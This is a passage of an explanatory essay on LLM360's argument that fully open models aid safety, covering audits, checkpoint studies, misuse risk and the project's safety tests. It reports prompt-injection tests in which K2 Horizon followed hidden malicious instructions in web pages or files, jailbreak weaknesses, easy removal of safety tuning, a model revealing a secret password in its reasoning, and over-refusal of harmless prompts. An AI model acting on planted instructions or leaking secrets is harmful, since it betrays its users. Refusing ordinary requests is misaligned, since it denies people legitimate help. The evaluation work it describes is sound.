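# LLM360's safety argument for fully open language models

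## What LLM360 releases and why it says openness helps safety

LLM360 is a research project of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. It publishes large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, along with nearly everything its engineers used to make them, including the training text, code, logs, and many copies of each model saved during training. Most developers who let the public download a model release only the finished model. The LLM360 team thinks outsiders need the rest too, mainly for science but partly for safety. The team argues that people who can see how a model was made can check it for faults, study its risks and repeat the work. It has also argued that one of its releases added no new danger because stronger models were already free to download.

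### Making a language model, and publishing one

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a computer adjusts during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Training starts with a large body of text, which the developers split into tokens (words or pieces of words). In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the software adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve later predictions. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes the training stages for LLM360's largest model. Pre-training used 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, and took most of the computing power. Mid-training then used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. In post-training, the model was trained on tasks such as web search and tool use, and a checking program scored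 the results.

Engineers save a model's weights at intervals during training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Checkpoints limit how much progress is lost in a crash. They also let researchers see when an ability or a bias appeared, or restart training partway through with different data.

Pre-training yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to refuse requests. Safety tuning teaches it to refuse harmful ones. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *LLM360*, safety-tuned Amber, one of the project's first two models, by training it on a collection of chatbot conversations and then on SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired answers with human judgments of which answer is better and which is safer. They named the result AmberSafe. Data filtering happens earlier, when developers remove hazardous material from the training text so that the model never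 learns it.

In *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team sorts language models by how much their makers publish. Makers of closed models, such as OpenAI's recent GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, keep the weights private and sell access through a website or a programming interface. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, have weights that anyone can download, but the training data and most details of the method stay private. A fully open model also comes with its data, training code, checkpoints and logs. LLM360 calls this "360 open source".

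Some developers released their models this fully before LLM360 began. In their 2023 paper, Liu and colleagues checked fourteen earlier models for seven things: training code, training settings, checkpoints of the weights, checkpoints of the optimiser (the part of the software that decides how far to shift each weight), the mix of data, the order of the data, and the data themselves. By their count, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, BLOOM and Pythia came with all seven. But those models had come out by February 2023, and none had trained on more than 0.4 trillion tokens. Of these seven things, Llama 2 and Qwen, released that summer, came with only the training settings, and Mistral and Yi, released that autumn, came with none. LLM360's founders wanted to release models of current size as fully as the earlier ones. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software,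 later put Amber and its sister model CrystalCoder on its initial list of systems that meet its definition of open-source AI.

### The organisations and the releases

MBZUAI launched LLM360 on 11 December 2023 with two companies: Petuum, which develops generative AI, and Cerebras, a Californian maker of AI computers. The project has since moved to MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models. The university had announced the institute before LLM360 appeared, according to Middle East AI News' *New framework for open-source LLMs*, and formally launched it in May 2025 with laboratories in Abu Dhabi, Paris and Silicon Valley (MBZUAI, 2025). Since September 2025 the model reports have carried the institute's name, and the download page of an older model, LLM360's *K2*, is now under the institute's account on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Eric Xing, MBZUAI's president and the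 institute's founder, and Zhengzhong Liu, first author of the 2023 paper, have remained in charge and led the design of both K2-V2 and K2 Horizon.

Amber and CrystalCoder are small models. K2-65B, which Liu, Tan and colleagues describe in *LLM360 K2* (2025), was the project's first attempt at a model the size of the larger Llamas. Nearly all earlier models released this openly had 12 billion parameters or fewer.

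| Release | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | What LLM360 published | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | December 2023 | 6.7 billion | 1.26 trillion | Weights, 360 checkpoints, data in training order, code, logs | Liu and colleagues, 2023 |
| CrystalCoder | December 2023 | 6.7 billion | 1.4 trillion | Weights, 143 checkpoints, data in training order, code, logs | Liu and colleagues, 2023 |
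| K2-65B | 2024 (report January 2025) | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | Weights, 140 checkpoints, data in training order, code, logs, notes on training failures | Liu and colleagues, 2025 |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | About 12 trillion in pre-training | Weights, training history, data for pre-training, mid-training and fine-tuning | *K2-V2* |
| K2 Horizon (six models) | September 2026 (report November 2026) | 0.9 to 375 billion | In pre-training: 5 trillion (smallest), 15.1 trillion (largest), 22 trillion (other four) | Weights, 380 checkpoints, pre-training data, code, logs; for later stages, the programs that generate the data | *K2-Horizon* |

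LLM360 released K2 Horizon in stages. It offered the final weights on the Hugging Face page for one version of the largest model, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, and promised the checkpoints, data and training code for later. The November report links to all of these.

K2-Think, a well-known reasoning model in the family, is missing from the table because it does not meet the project's own standard. Cheng, Fan and colleagues built it in September 2025 on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba (*K2-Think*, 2025). They published their code and weights and used public datasets for their own part of the training, but the pre-training data belong to Alibaba, so LLM360 cannot release them. When MBZUAI announced K2 Horizon, it counted K2-Think as a step on the way to "end-to-end transparency", which somewhat overstates the model's openness. Its successor, K2-Think V2, from January 2026, is more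 open because it is built on LLM360's own K2-V2, as its entry in the European Open Source AI Index records.

### What the team has written about safety

LLM360 started while governments were arguing about open weights. Meta had released Llama 2 in July 2023, and officials worried that anyone with such weights could remove the safety tuning and that nobody could recall the weights once they were released. Many researchers and smaller companies feared that restrictions would leave the technology to a few large firms. In October 2023 a US executive order called for a public consultation on openly available "dual-use foundation models", its term for large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration ran the consultation in 2024.

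The project's papers barely discuss that debate. Their earliest statement on safety is about 220 words on "Responsible Usage" near the end of the 2023 paper. Liu and colleagues start from the premise that everyone in the chain of production has to manage a model's risks, and therefore has to know about them. Transparency, they write, "can help make the potential risks known to stakeholders". Their example is bias, by which they mean social stereotypes, discrimination, and languages or subjects that the model covers poorly. A company considering Amber could inspect the exact training data, look at the project's bias measurements, and review these risks before deploying the model. They add that sharing the data and a reproducible record of the training also helps reduce risks, because researchers can reuse this setting for experiments and "design better guardrails".

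Bias is a convenient example because well-meaning users want to avoid it, and more information helps them do so. Liu and colleagues don't mention deliberate misuse, such as someone seeking help with a cyberattack, or people who download the weights and remove the guardrails.

Tao, Li and colleagues (2024) make a stronger case for inspection in *CRYSTAL*, their paper on CrystalCoder. In an appendix headed "Responsible Research", they complain that the technology is still poorly understood and that much of what developers learn stays private because training is so expensive. They see publishing as the remedy and write, "By making all data available, our models are fully auditable," meaning that anyone can see where the text came from, how the team obtained it and what it contains. This claim is about access, and they do not address whether anyone can make sense of more than a trillion tokens.

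The same appendix's two paragraphs on "Ethical Use" are more guarded. The team publishes its models' scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic language, and TruthfulQA, a test for common falsehoods. It reports "rigorous filtering to remove harmful data" but will not guarantee safe output, and it asks all users to run their own tests before adopting a model. The filtering claim fits Amber only loosely, because Amber's makers combined existing public datasets without further cleaning. Any filtering was done by the people who assembled those datasets.

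Liu and colleagues first made the claim about added risk in the K2-65B paper, in four sentences at the end of a passage on licences. They acknowledge that open models carry risks but believe that their final model "does not add additional risks to the field", especially since better-performing open-weight models such as Llama 3 exist. They add that larger open releases will let researchers study the security and safety problems of models of that size.

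This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. It covers only the final model, not the checkpoints, data and code, most of which Meta never published for Llama 3. It also depends on K2-65B being the weaker model. That was a fair description, but the team would have to repeat the comparison for each new release, and it says it aims to build stronger models.

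### How much of the case for openness is about safety

The safety argument takes up only a page or two across three papers, far less than scientific access and lower cost. The 2023 paper opens with three complaints: the training data for most models is unknown, published results are hard to reproduce, and research groups waste money repeating one another's work. Bias comes up under the first of these, but safety in any wider sense does not. In its launch post, LLM360 (2023) named wider access, better research and less wasted computing as its goals. A student with no graphics processor could browse the intermediate results, and a laboratory with one or more could continue from a checkpoint without paying for the whole run. Safety was not among the goals, but the hardware partner, Cerebras (2023), described the release method in its own announcement as "advancing transparency and safety" by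 making the work reproducible.

The later texts keep the same order of priorities. For K2-65B, the team stressed that it had matched Llama 2 70B with about 35% less computation. For K2-V2, it said that publishing everything would advance open science and help people who adapt models. At the launch of K2 Horizon, Xing told Reuters that he wanted to show policymakers and regulators that "openness and competitive performance are not mutually exclusive", as reported in The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). Good performance is hardly reassuring to a policymaker worried about misuse. Xing's other argument, quoted by the technology site tbreak, was about method: "Science works when others can see the data, follow the method". In its standing description of itself, the project expresses a more political hope, that a community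 building artificial general intelligence in the open "can ensure ethical AGI development", but it does not explain how.

LLM360's safety testing has grown. The K2 Horizon report devotes about ten of its roughly 135 pages to how the models respond to harmful requests. Any developer could run the same kind of test on a closed model, and the report does not argue in those pages that openness improved the results.

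LLM360 makes its safety argument only in short passages, which together contain four claims. Three are about benefits of openness that depend mostly on releasing the data, checkpoints and code, which sets LLM360 apart from other developers. In the fourth, LLM360 denies a downside of releasing the final weights, which every open-weight developer also publishes. That denial could be wrong even if the benefits are real.

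- Openness enables auditing. Outsiders with the exact training data can find a model's faults before anyone relies on it. For this to count as a safety gain, the published data must be complete, and someone must have the means and the motive to search them.
- Openness enables safety research. With checkpoints and data, researchers can trace how harmful behaviour develops and try out better safeguards. The test is whether they have learned things this way that the final weights alone would not have shown them.
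- Openness enables reproduction. Other groups can repeat the training and confirm what the developers report. That requires a full recipe, and for the larger models it also requires a very large computing budget.
- The releases add no risk. People who want to do harm gain nothing from an LLM360 model that they could not get elsewhere. This depends on what else is available on the day of release, and on whether the additional material makes a model easier to misuse.

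## What outsiders can check with the data, checkpoints and code

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can already do much safety work on it, such as counting how often it refuses harmful requests, examining its internal activity, or training it further. LLM360's claims about auditing, research and reproduction depend on what the training data, intermediate checkpoints and code add. These materials mostly help answer questions about the model's training history, which is very hard to recover from the final weights.

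| Published item | Safety question it helps to answer | Why the final weights fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | How much private or hazardous text can the model repeat? | Testers can try only the texts they already suspect |
| Order of the data | Does it matter how late in training a text appears? | The weights carry no dates |
| Checkpoints | When did a harmful tendency appear? | They show only the end state |
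| Training code and settings | Would different data have prevented the problem? | Someone has to train a second model that differs in one respect |
| Optimiser states | Does the published recipe really lead from one checkpoint to the next? | Restarting without them changes the result |
| Training logs | Where did training fail, and what did the engineers do about it? | Repairs leave no readable trace |

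### How much of its training text Amber can repeat

Liu and colleagues gave a first demonstration in their 2023 paper. Language models can repeat passages of their training text word for word, which is a privacy problem if the passages contain personal details. To measure this in Amber, the team took the first 64 tokens of a training sequence, gave the model the first 32, and let it generate the next 32. The memorisation score is the share of generated tokens that match the original:

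score(k, l) = (1/l) Σ 1[S(k+i) = G(k+i)], summed over i = 1 to l

k is the length of the prompt and l is the length of the continuation, both 32 tokens in this study. S is the real text and G is the generated text, and the bracket is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise. If 24 of the 32 tokens match, the score is 24/32 = 0.75. A sequence counts as extractable only if its score is 1.

The score compares tokens position by position, so it can miss near-copies. Suppose the model repeats four tokens correctly, inserts one extra token, and then continues the passage perfectly. Every later token is one place off, so the score is about 4/32, or 0.125.

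Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 sequences from each of Amber's 360 data chunks and tested ten checkpoints. More than 1% of the sequences were fully extractable. Amber was trained on roughly 615 million sequences of 2,048 tokens, so if the sample is representative, the model can complete the opening of over six million of them. Liu and colleagues do not break down the extractable sequences by content. Some may well be software licences and other boilerplate, which would matter much less than someone's medical history.

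Because the order of the data is public, the team could also compare chunks that a checkpoint had just trained on with older chunks and with chunks still to come. The chunks still to come served as a comparison group, since a model can sometimes complete predictable text that it never trained on. The checkpoints memorised the most recent data best. The memorisation score for a given chunk fell slightly as training went on and then rose again, so a developer can't rely on later training to remove sensitive text.

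Final weights alone can reveal a lot of memorisation. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. About 32% of Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart* could be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, whose training data Meta has not released, compared with 0.2% from Pythia 12B, part of the research group EleutherAI's fully open family. But the researchers had to choose the books themselves, and to separate models known to have trained on Books3, a large collection of books, from those they could only infer had trained on some of the same titles. With Amber, a tester can draw passages at random from the whole training set and estimate an overall rate of memorisation.

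Auditors looking for specific content in the training data, such as hazardous instructions or personal records, need to search trillions of tokens, which is hard. The K2 Team has published code for a search tool, Search360, that auditors could use, although the team built it to help generate synthetic training text. The team ran it over 994 million web documents. According to *K2-Horizon*, one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs) handled about 19 queries a second.

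Outsiders could also check whether test questions leaked into the training data. A model trained on a safety test's questions may pass the test without being any safer. The K2 Team scanned its data against 208 benchmarks but removed matching documents only for the 18 whose results it reports. It acknowledges that the scan misses paraphrased or translated questions. Anyone relying on one of the other benchmarks can repeat the scan on the published data.

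### When signs of trustworthiness appear in training

*Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest outside use of Amber for safety research. It studies when, during pre-training, a model begins to represent distinctions such as true and false or toxic and harmless. It uses one dataset for each of five properties: truthfulness, toxicity, privacy, stereotyping and robustness. For the robustness dataset, the researchers randomly changed the case of 5% of the letters in each sentence.

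For each of the 360 checkpoints, they fed in the sentences and recorded the activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, at the last token in each of the 32 layers. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on each layer's activations to sort the sentences into the two classes, using four-fifths of the sentences for training and the rest for testing. That makes 360 × 32, or 11,520, probes for each dataset.

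Accuracy rose within the first 80 checkpoints of pre-training, or about 280 billion tokens, and then fluctuated. It was highest in the middle layers.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but the model may not use it when it answers. Amber may be an example. When Liu and colleagues tested all 360 checkpoints on TruthfulQA, the score seemed to fall as training went on, although Qian and colleagues' probes could by then tell true statements from false ones in the same dataset. This is only suggestive because the two teams measured different things, but nobody could have noticed the pattern from the final weights alone.

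Qian and colleagues also tried to improve AmberChat, the conversational version of Amber, with a checkpoint from halfway through pre-training. They averaged the checkpoint's activations on truthful examples, subtracted the average on untruthful ones, and added a multiple of the difference to AmberChat's activations as it generated text. A combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 0.37 to 0.68.

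This result gives LLM360's case limited support, because someone with only the finished chatbot could have achieved nearly all of the gain. The same kind of vector computed from AmberChat itself brought the score to 0.66. For stereotyping, AmberChat's own vector did slightly better than the checkpoint's. The truthfulness vector also lowered AmberChat's scores on fairness, robustness and general knowledge. When the team tried a vector built from general safety data, AmberSafe, the version with ordinary safety tuning, still did best overall.

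Qian and colleagues needed LLM360's data and code for their last experiment. They reran the start of Amber's training from random weights and saved checkpoints more often than LLM360 had. At first, the layers retained more and more information about both the input sentences and their labels, such as true or false. In a much longer second phase, the layers lost information about the input while still gaining information about the labels. The researchers call these phases fitting and compression.

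The researchers list several limits. The study covers only five properties, and a fine-tuned GPT-3 model judged the truthfulness of the answers. They found no larger model with public checkpoints, so they worked at about 7 billion parameters, with a partial check on OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's fully open family. Probes also become uninformative once their accuracy stops rising. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) proposes a second measure for that situation and tests it on OLMo.

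### Later safety research mostly uses OLMo

In July 2026 LLM360 still offered all 360 Amber checkpoints for download, and researchers use them, though mostly for purposes other than safety. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) compares ten of them with human brain activity. *ULPack* (2026) uses part of two consecutive checkpoints to test a compression method. The closest to safety is *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), which uses six Amber checkpoints alongside two OLMo models. The finding in its title may apply to safety tuning, which is a kind of fine-tuning, but the researchers did not set out to study safety.

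The safety studies of 2025 and 2026 that follow a model through training rely mainly on OLMo. One of them, *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025), gives a more precise version of Qian and colleagues' main result. It builds a detector for harmful content from a model's internal activity and tests it on successive OLMo 2 checkpoints. The detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 50 after one billion tokens of training, 77 after 210 billion and 80 after about five trillion. About nine-tenths of the gain during pre-training therefore came in roughly the first 4% of the tokens. Instruction tuning then raised the score to 90.

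*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows which questions need this kind of release. To test whether a model's "thinking" mode affects how often it gives unsafe answers, the researchers switched the mode on and off in Qwen3, an open-weight model. They needed OLMo 3's checkpoints to study how safety changes from one stage of training to the next. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) also uses OLMo 3, to trace sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, from pre-training onward.

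Some questions require training new models. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), researchers trained several copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model with different amounts of toxic text from the forum 4chan, up to 25% of the data. The more toxic text the models trained on, the better they recognised toxicity. A moderate amount also improved their general ability. Nobody could have learned this by examining a single finished model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study on OLMo 2 of how to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, required access to that data.

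These studies are good evidence that full openness helps safety research, but much weaker evidence that LLM360's own releases have helped. Most of this work could have gone ahead unchanged without Amber. OLMo has offered newer models, small versions that take little compute to retrain, and checkpoints from the later stages of training, where developers shape how a model responds to requests. K2 Horizon now has all of these too, but its full release came only in November 2026.

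### Gaps in the published record

Other groups need a complete record of a training run to repeat it exactly, and none of LLM360's releases is quite complete. In the comparison table of their 2023 paper, Liu and colleagues wrongly list Amber's optimiser states as published. A few pages later they write that they "did not manage to save the optimizer states". Amber's optimiser keeps running averages of earlier adjustments and uses them to decide the next one. Anyone who restarts from an Amber checkpoint begins with those averages empty, so the new run follows a somewhat different path from the original. The same thing happened whenever LLM360 resumed its own run.

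Training also failed on four of Amber's 360 data chunks, because the software could no longer compute a valid error value. The team skipped those chunks and trained on the first four again at the end. An auditor has to know which chunks were skipped before treating the published text as the text Amber learned from. For part of the run, the team saved checkpoints at lower numerical precision than it used in training, so some early checkpoints are rounded copies.

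Even the number of CrystalCoder checkpoints is unclear. The 2023 paper gives 143, while Tao and colleagues give 136 in their abstract and 152 in the text.

Storage limited the release of K2-65B's checkpoints. The team saved 360 checkpoints in the first stage of training, each larger than 100 gigabytes, but had uploaded only 120 when Liu and colleagues published their report in January 2025. LLM360's *K2-V1* collection lists the main model page as last updated in July 2024, which suggests that the other 240 were never uploaded. The team did release extra checkpoints from two loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's error. It had let training continue for a few steps after each spike so that others could study the failure.

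Outsiders could inspect some K2 Horizon models earlier than others. According to *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, a September 2026 download page from the Institute of Foundation Models, the 7B model's checkpoints, data and code were already public. For the model in *K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B*, as for the flagship, only the final weights were public. The version in *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* was not yet the finished model. The fuller release in November included 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. Anyone who adopted the flagship in September did so before outsiders could audit its data.

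The release still lacks parts of the training text. The K2 Team does not redistribute the public datasets it used, though readers can get most of them from their original publishers. It also does not redistribute its multilingual text, which makes up about 7% of the mix and includes an Arabic corpus assembled for the Jais model family. The 2023 paper said open data would let people inspect risks such as poor coverage of some languages.

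The published programs for the later training stages cannot fully replace the data they generated, because a program that uses another language model to write text will produce different text on a second run. This gap matters because those stages strongly affect how the finished model behaves. Amber is more complete in this respect, since the European Open Source AI Index lists its fine-tuning data as "shared and documented".

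### What it costs to use the openness

Amber's training processed about 582,400 tokens a second on 224 GPUs. At that speed, training on 1.26 trillion tokens takes about 25 days, or 135,000 GPU-hours. At two dollars per GPU-hour, that would cost around $270,000, not counting crashes or failed attempts. A well-funded university group could afford that. But training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so K2-V2 needed about a hundred times as much computation as Amber. Very few organisations that might want to check K2-V2 could afford to retrain it.

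Even a group that could afford a second run would not get identical weights. During the K2 Horizon flagship's pre-training, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, usually after a loss spike. At one point the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times, and it got past the problem only after a rollback to an earlier one. A group repeating the run would probably meet different spikes and have to make its own repairs.

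Critics could fairly object that this kind of openness mainly helps people who hardly need it. LLM360 has answered that smaller laboratories can use the published record instead of doing the training run themselves.

Researchers who only want to observe a model can use its released checkpoints and avoid the cost of training. Qian and colleagues could probe 360 stages of Amber's training this way. The main experiments in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* took about six hours on Apple hardware. The smallest K2 Horizon model has 36 checkpoints of 2.2 gigabytes each, which would fit on a laptop. The flagship's final weights take up 758 gigabytes, so even observing its training history requires substantial hardware.

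Checkpoints also let outsiders rerun part of the training with relatively little compute. One Amber chunk holds about 3.5 billion tokens, and training on it takes around 375 GPU-hours, or two days on a machine with eight GPUs. In principle, an auditor could test whether LLM360 trained Amber on the data it published by starting from one checkpoint, training on the next chunk, and comparing the result with the next published checkpoint. This test is unreliable for most of the run because the optimiser states are missing, which makes the auditor's weights diverge from the original for reasons unrelated to the data.

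The safety argument is weakest for experiments that change the training, such as adding or removing toxic text. Training each new version costs money, so researchers use small models and hope the results carry over. The K2 Team's work on data mixes gives reason to doubt that they always do. In its trials with 1.5 billion parameters, the mix richest in instruction-style text scored best of three, averaging 40.5 against 36.6 for a mix with more web text. But the team forecast that the web-heavy mix would score higher in a model of about 31 billion parameters, with 57.4 against 55.1. Safety results from small models could reverse in the same way, and the groups able to check at full size are mostly those that already train large models.

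## Misuse and the impossibility of recalling a release

LLM360 can't choose who uses its models, so whatever helps an auditor is also available to someone planning a crime. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for dangerous requests, block accounts, add filters or switch the model off. A developer that publishes the weights can't do any of this for the copies people download, and it can't make users install a safer version. Anyone with the weights can also train away the safety tuning.

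Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argue against publishing the most capable models. They accept that open release had done more good than harm until then, but worry that later models could help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. They thought existing models had arguably not reached that point. Two years later, some developers of closed models were less sure. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, cite Anthropic's statement that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use biological weapons. They estimate that open-weight models are only six to twelve months behind closed ones.

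### Why waiting keeps the choice open

The argument from irreversibility runs as follows:

1. Developers can't be sure what a model is able to do before they release it. People have often discovered abilities only afterwards, and users can add new ones through further training.
2. If a developer has kept the weights private and a serious danger appears, it can restrict or withdraw the model.
3. If it has published the weights, it can't. It can offer a corrected version, but the people who want to exploit the flaw have every reason to keep the old one.
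4. A developer that waits can still publish later, after more testing or once society has better defences. A developer that publishes can't go back to waiting.
5. So when the possible harm is extreme and nobody knows how likely it is, the developer should wait.

Seger and colleagues conclude only that developers should not publish some such models "at least initially", which allows for later release.

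A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the harm that publishing it would then do, and c the cost of delay if the model turns out to be safe. If the delay reveals which case is true, waiting is better when

pH > (1 − p)c

If p is 1%, waiting is justified only when the harm, H, is more than 99 times the loss from delay. Amber was a weak model even in 2023, and H was so small that there was little reason to wait. For a model that could help someone start an epidemic, a very small p would be enough to justify waiting. The calculation also assumes that nobody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. If someone did, waiting would prevent little harm.

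Defenders of open release reply that waiting keeps outside researchers from studying a model's flaws, slows other people's work, and leaves control with a few large companies. Some of this harm is permanent too, since a lost year of research can't be recovered. These harms are a good reason to publish models of modest ability, but a weaker reason to publish a model that might contribute to mass deaths.

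Another reply is that private weights can leak. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and someone leaked them within about a week. Seger and colleagues expect such leaks to be frequent, because the files are small enough to copy and share easily. This weakens the second step of the argument, but a developer can reduce the risk of theft with better security, whereas publishing the weights makes the loss of control certain.

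Staged release is a compromise in which a developer starts with a small group of users or auditors and widens access as evidence comes in. It can also fail, as the LLaMA leak showed. LLM360 released K2 Horizon's flagship in stages, but it published the final weights before the data and checkpoints, which is the wrong order for finding problems before the weights are public. A fully open project could instead publish its training data and let outsiders search it before releasing any weights, which a developer that keeps its data secret can't do.

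### What the data, code and checkpoints add

Everything so far applies to any open-weight model. Seger and colleagues also argue that each further component a developer publishes makes it easier for others to reproduce, modify and use a model. They call for research into what each combination of components makes possible, which LLM360's safety evaluations don't cover.

LLM360 publishes base models and checkpoints with no refusal training. These probably save a malicious user very little effort, because safety tuning is already easy to remove. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing methods for making safeguards tamper-resistant. Projects that are not fully open also release base models, and K2-Think started from one that Alibaba had published.

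Early checkpoints would matter more if safety tuning became hard to remove. A malicious user could then start from a checkpoint saved before the tuning. A project that publishes every stage of training can therefore rely only on safeguards present from the start of pre-training.

Optimiser states could reduce the computing power needed to continue pre-training, since the new run would not have to rebuild its running averages. Liu and colleagues suggest that people building a medical or legal model could resume from a checkpoint halfway through pre-training. Someone with malicious intentions could do the same, but it takes far more computing power than fine-tuning the finished model, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't need the old optimiser states. The added danger is plausible but speculative, and it doesn't apply to Amber because the team never saved the states.

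There is much better evidence that published data and recipes help other people build models. Amber's makers, for example, combined public datasets, used LLaMA's architecture and followed its training settings as closely as they could. Such recipes also become cheaper to use. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training a model as good as GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 by September 2022.

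That evidence is about building models and doesn't show that anyone has used a recipe to do harm. Someone who wants K2 Horizon's abilities can download it. The recipe matters more to a well-funded group that wants a different model, such as one trained on material the original developers left out.

### LLM360's own safety tests

LLM360's first release included a safety-tuned model, AmberSafe, alongside Amber and AmberChat, so anyone who wanted a model without safety tuning could download one of the others. Liu and colleagues scored AmberSafe only on four general benchmarks and reported no results on whether it refuses harmful requests. AmberSafe scored much higher than AmberChat on TruthfulQA (55.4 against 40.7), but that benchmark tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

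Cheng and colleagues tested K2-Think on 100 prompts from each of 23 safety benchmarks. It scored 0.75 out of 1 overall. The model did well at staying safe over long conversations (0.89) and at refusing high-risk requests (0.83). It did worse against jailbreaks (0.72), which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and on cybersecurity and data protection (0.56). When prompts asked for help with cyberattacks, it scored only 0.47. The team wrote that it was working on some of these weaknesses in its "public facing deployment", the version on its own website, but repairs there don't reach copies people have already downloaded.

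The K2 Team tested K2-V2 more widely, with 14,700 prompts from 72 datasets. Some were harmful prompts that the model should refuse, and others were harmless prompts that it should answer. *K2-V2* reports 12,702 desired responses, or 86.41%. The safety rate was above 97% in both chemistry and biology.

Those high rates may partly reflect a model that refuses anything that sounds dangerous. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, K2-V2 scored 0.11. A typical prompt of this kind asks how to "kill" a Python program, meaning to stop it. Jailbreaks were the other main problem, making up more than half of the datasets on which the model scored below 0.8, even though the team had trained it to resist them.

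K2-V2 also writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the team checked whether the reasoning was as safe as the answer. The difference in safety varied by dataset. In one test, the model had to keep a password secret but sometimes wrote it in its reasoning.

For K2 Horizon the team built a new set of 88 chat tasks, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra judge the answers, and ran K2-V2 again for comparison. *K2-Horizon* gives these scores, where higher is better:

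| Area | K2-V2 | K2 Horizon 375B |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.901 | 0.901 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.967 | 0.918 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 0.911 | 0.828 |
| Answering harmless requests | 0.637 | 0.800 |

The newer model is more helpful and somewhat easier to trick. K2-V2's score of 0.967 on jailbreaks is surprising, given the weakness the team found a year earlier. The prompts and the judge had both changed, so the new scores are not comparable with the earlier 86.41%. This is also a reason not to put much weight on any single safety score.

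K2 Horizon did worse when it could act through a web browser, a file system or other tools. The K2 Team gave it 254 malicious tasks, and it provided no usable help in 58.3% of them, compared with 71.6% for GLM-5.2, an open-weight competitor. In 40 of the tasks, the user's request was harmless but a web page, file or tool output contained hidden malicious instructions. K2 Horizon fully refused in only one of these and gave at least partly usable help towards the harmful goal in 25, including 22 where the help was substantial or complete. The team concluded that the model recognises dangerous words better than dangerous actions. It advises against leaving any of the six models to work unattended with broad permissions. That advice is useful for a company but won't restrain someone who downloads the model to cause harm.

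### Why refusal rates say little about open weights

All these tests measure a model as its developers released it. For the chat tests, the K2 Team assumed a hostile user at an ordinary chat interface. The team did not test what K2 Horizon would do after someone retrained it, or whether the model could give real help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A refusal rate measures a model's behavior, not its capability. Two models might both refuse 97% of dangerous biology questions, even if one has very little capability in biology and the other can perform at an expert level. Once someone has trained away the refusals, only the second could help them cause harm. Refusal rates are still useful to a company choosing a model for a customer service chatbot, because the company doesn't want to remove the safeguards.

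OpenAI ran a more relevant test before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained the larger model to be as capable as it could in biology and cyberattacks. The resulting model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its threshold for high risk. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of existing open-weight models.

A worst-case test depends on the skill of the people attacking the model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their own attacks give only a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour. Someone may find a better attack a year after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model. Even so, such a test addresses the danger specific to open weights, and LLM360 could run one. O'Brien and colleagues' attacks on models of about Amber's size took around 17 hours on two GPUs.

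### Filtering the training data

Data filtering suits open release better than safety tuning, which a malicious user can remove. If hazardous material was filtered out of the training data, that user has to find it and teach it to the model.

To test this, O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on the full data and others on filtered versions. The team filtered the data so that the models would learn as little as possible about biology relevant to weapons. It measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for it. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team also used versions that were harder to game, including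 one that never shows the model the options side by side.

The filter works in two stages. A program first searches each document for terms from a list and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the pre-training documents passed this stage. A small language model then classifies the remaining documents to determine which are removed. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power of training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged by the first, or 8.42% of the pre-training set.

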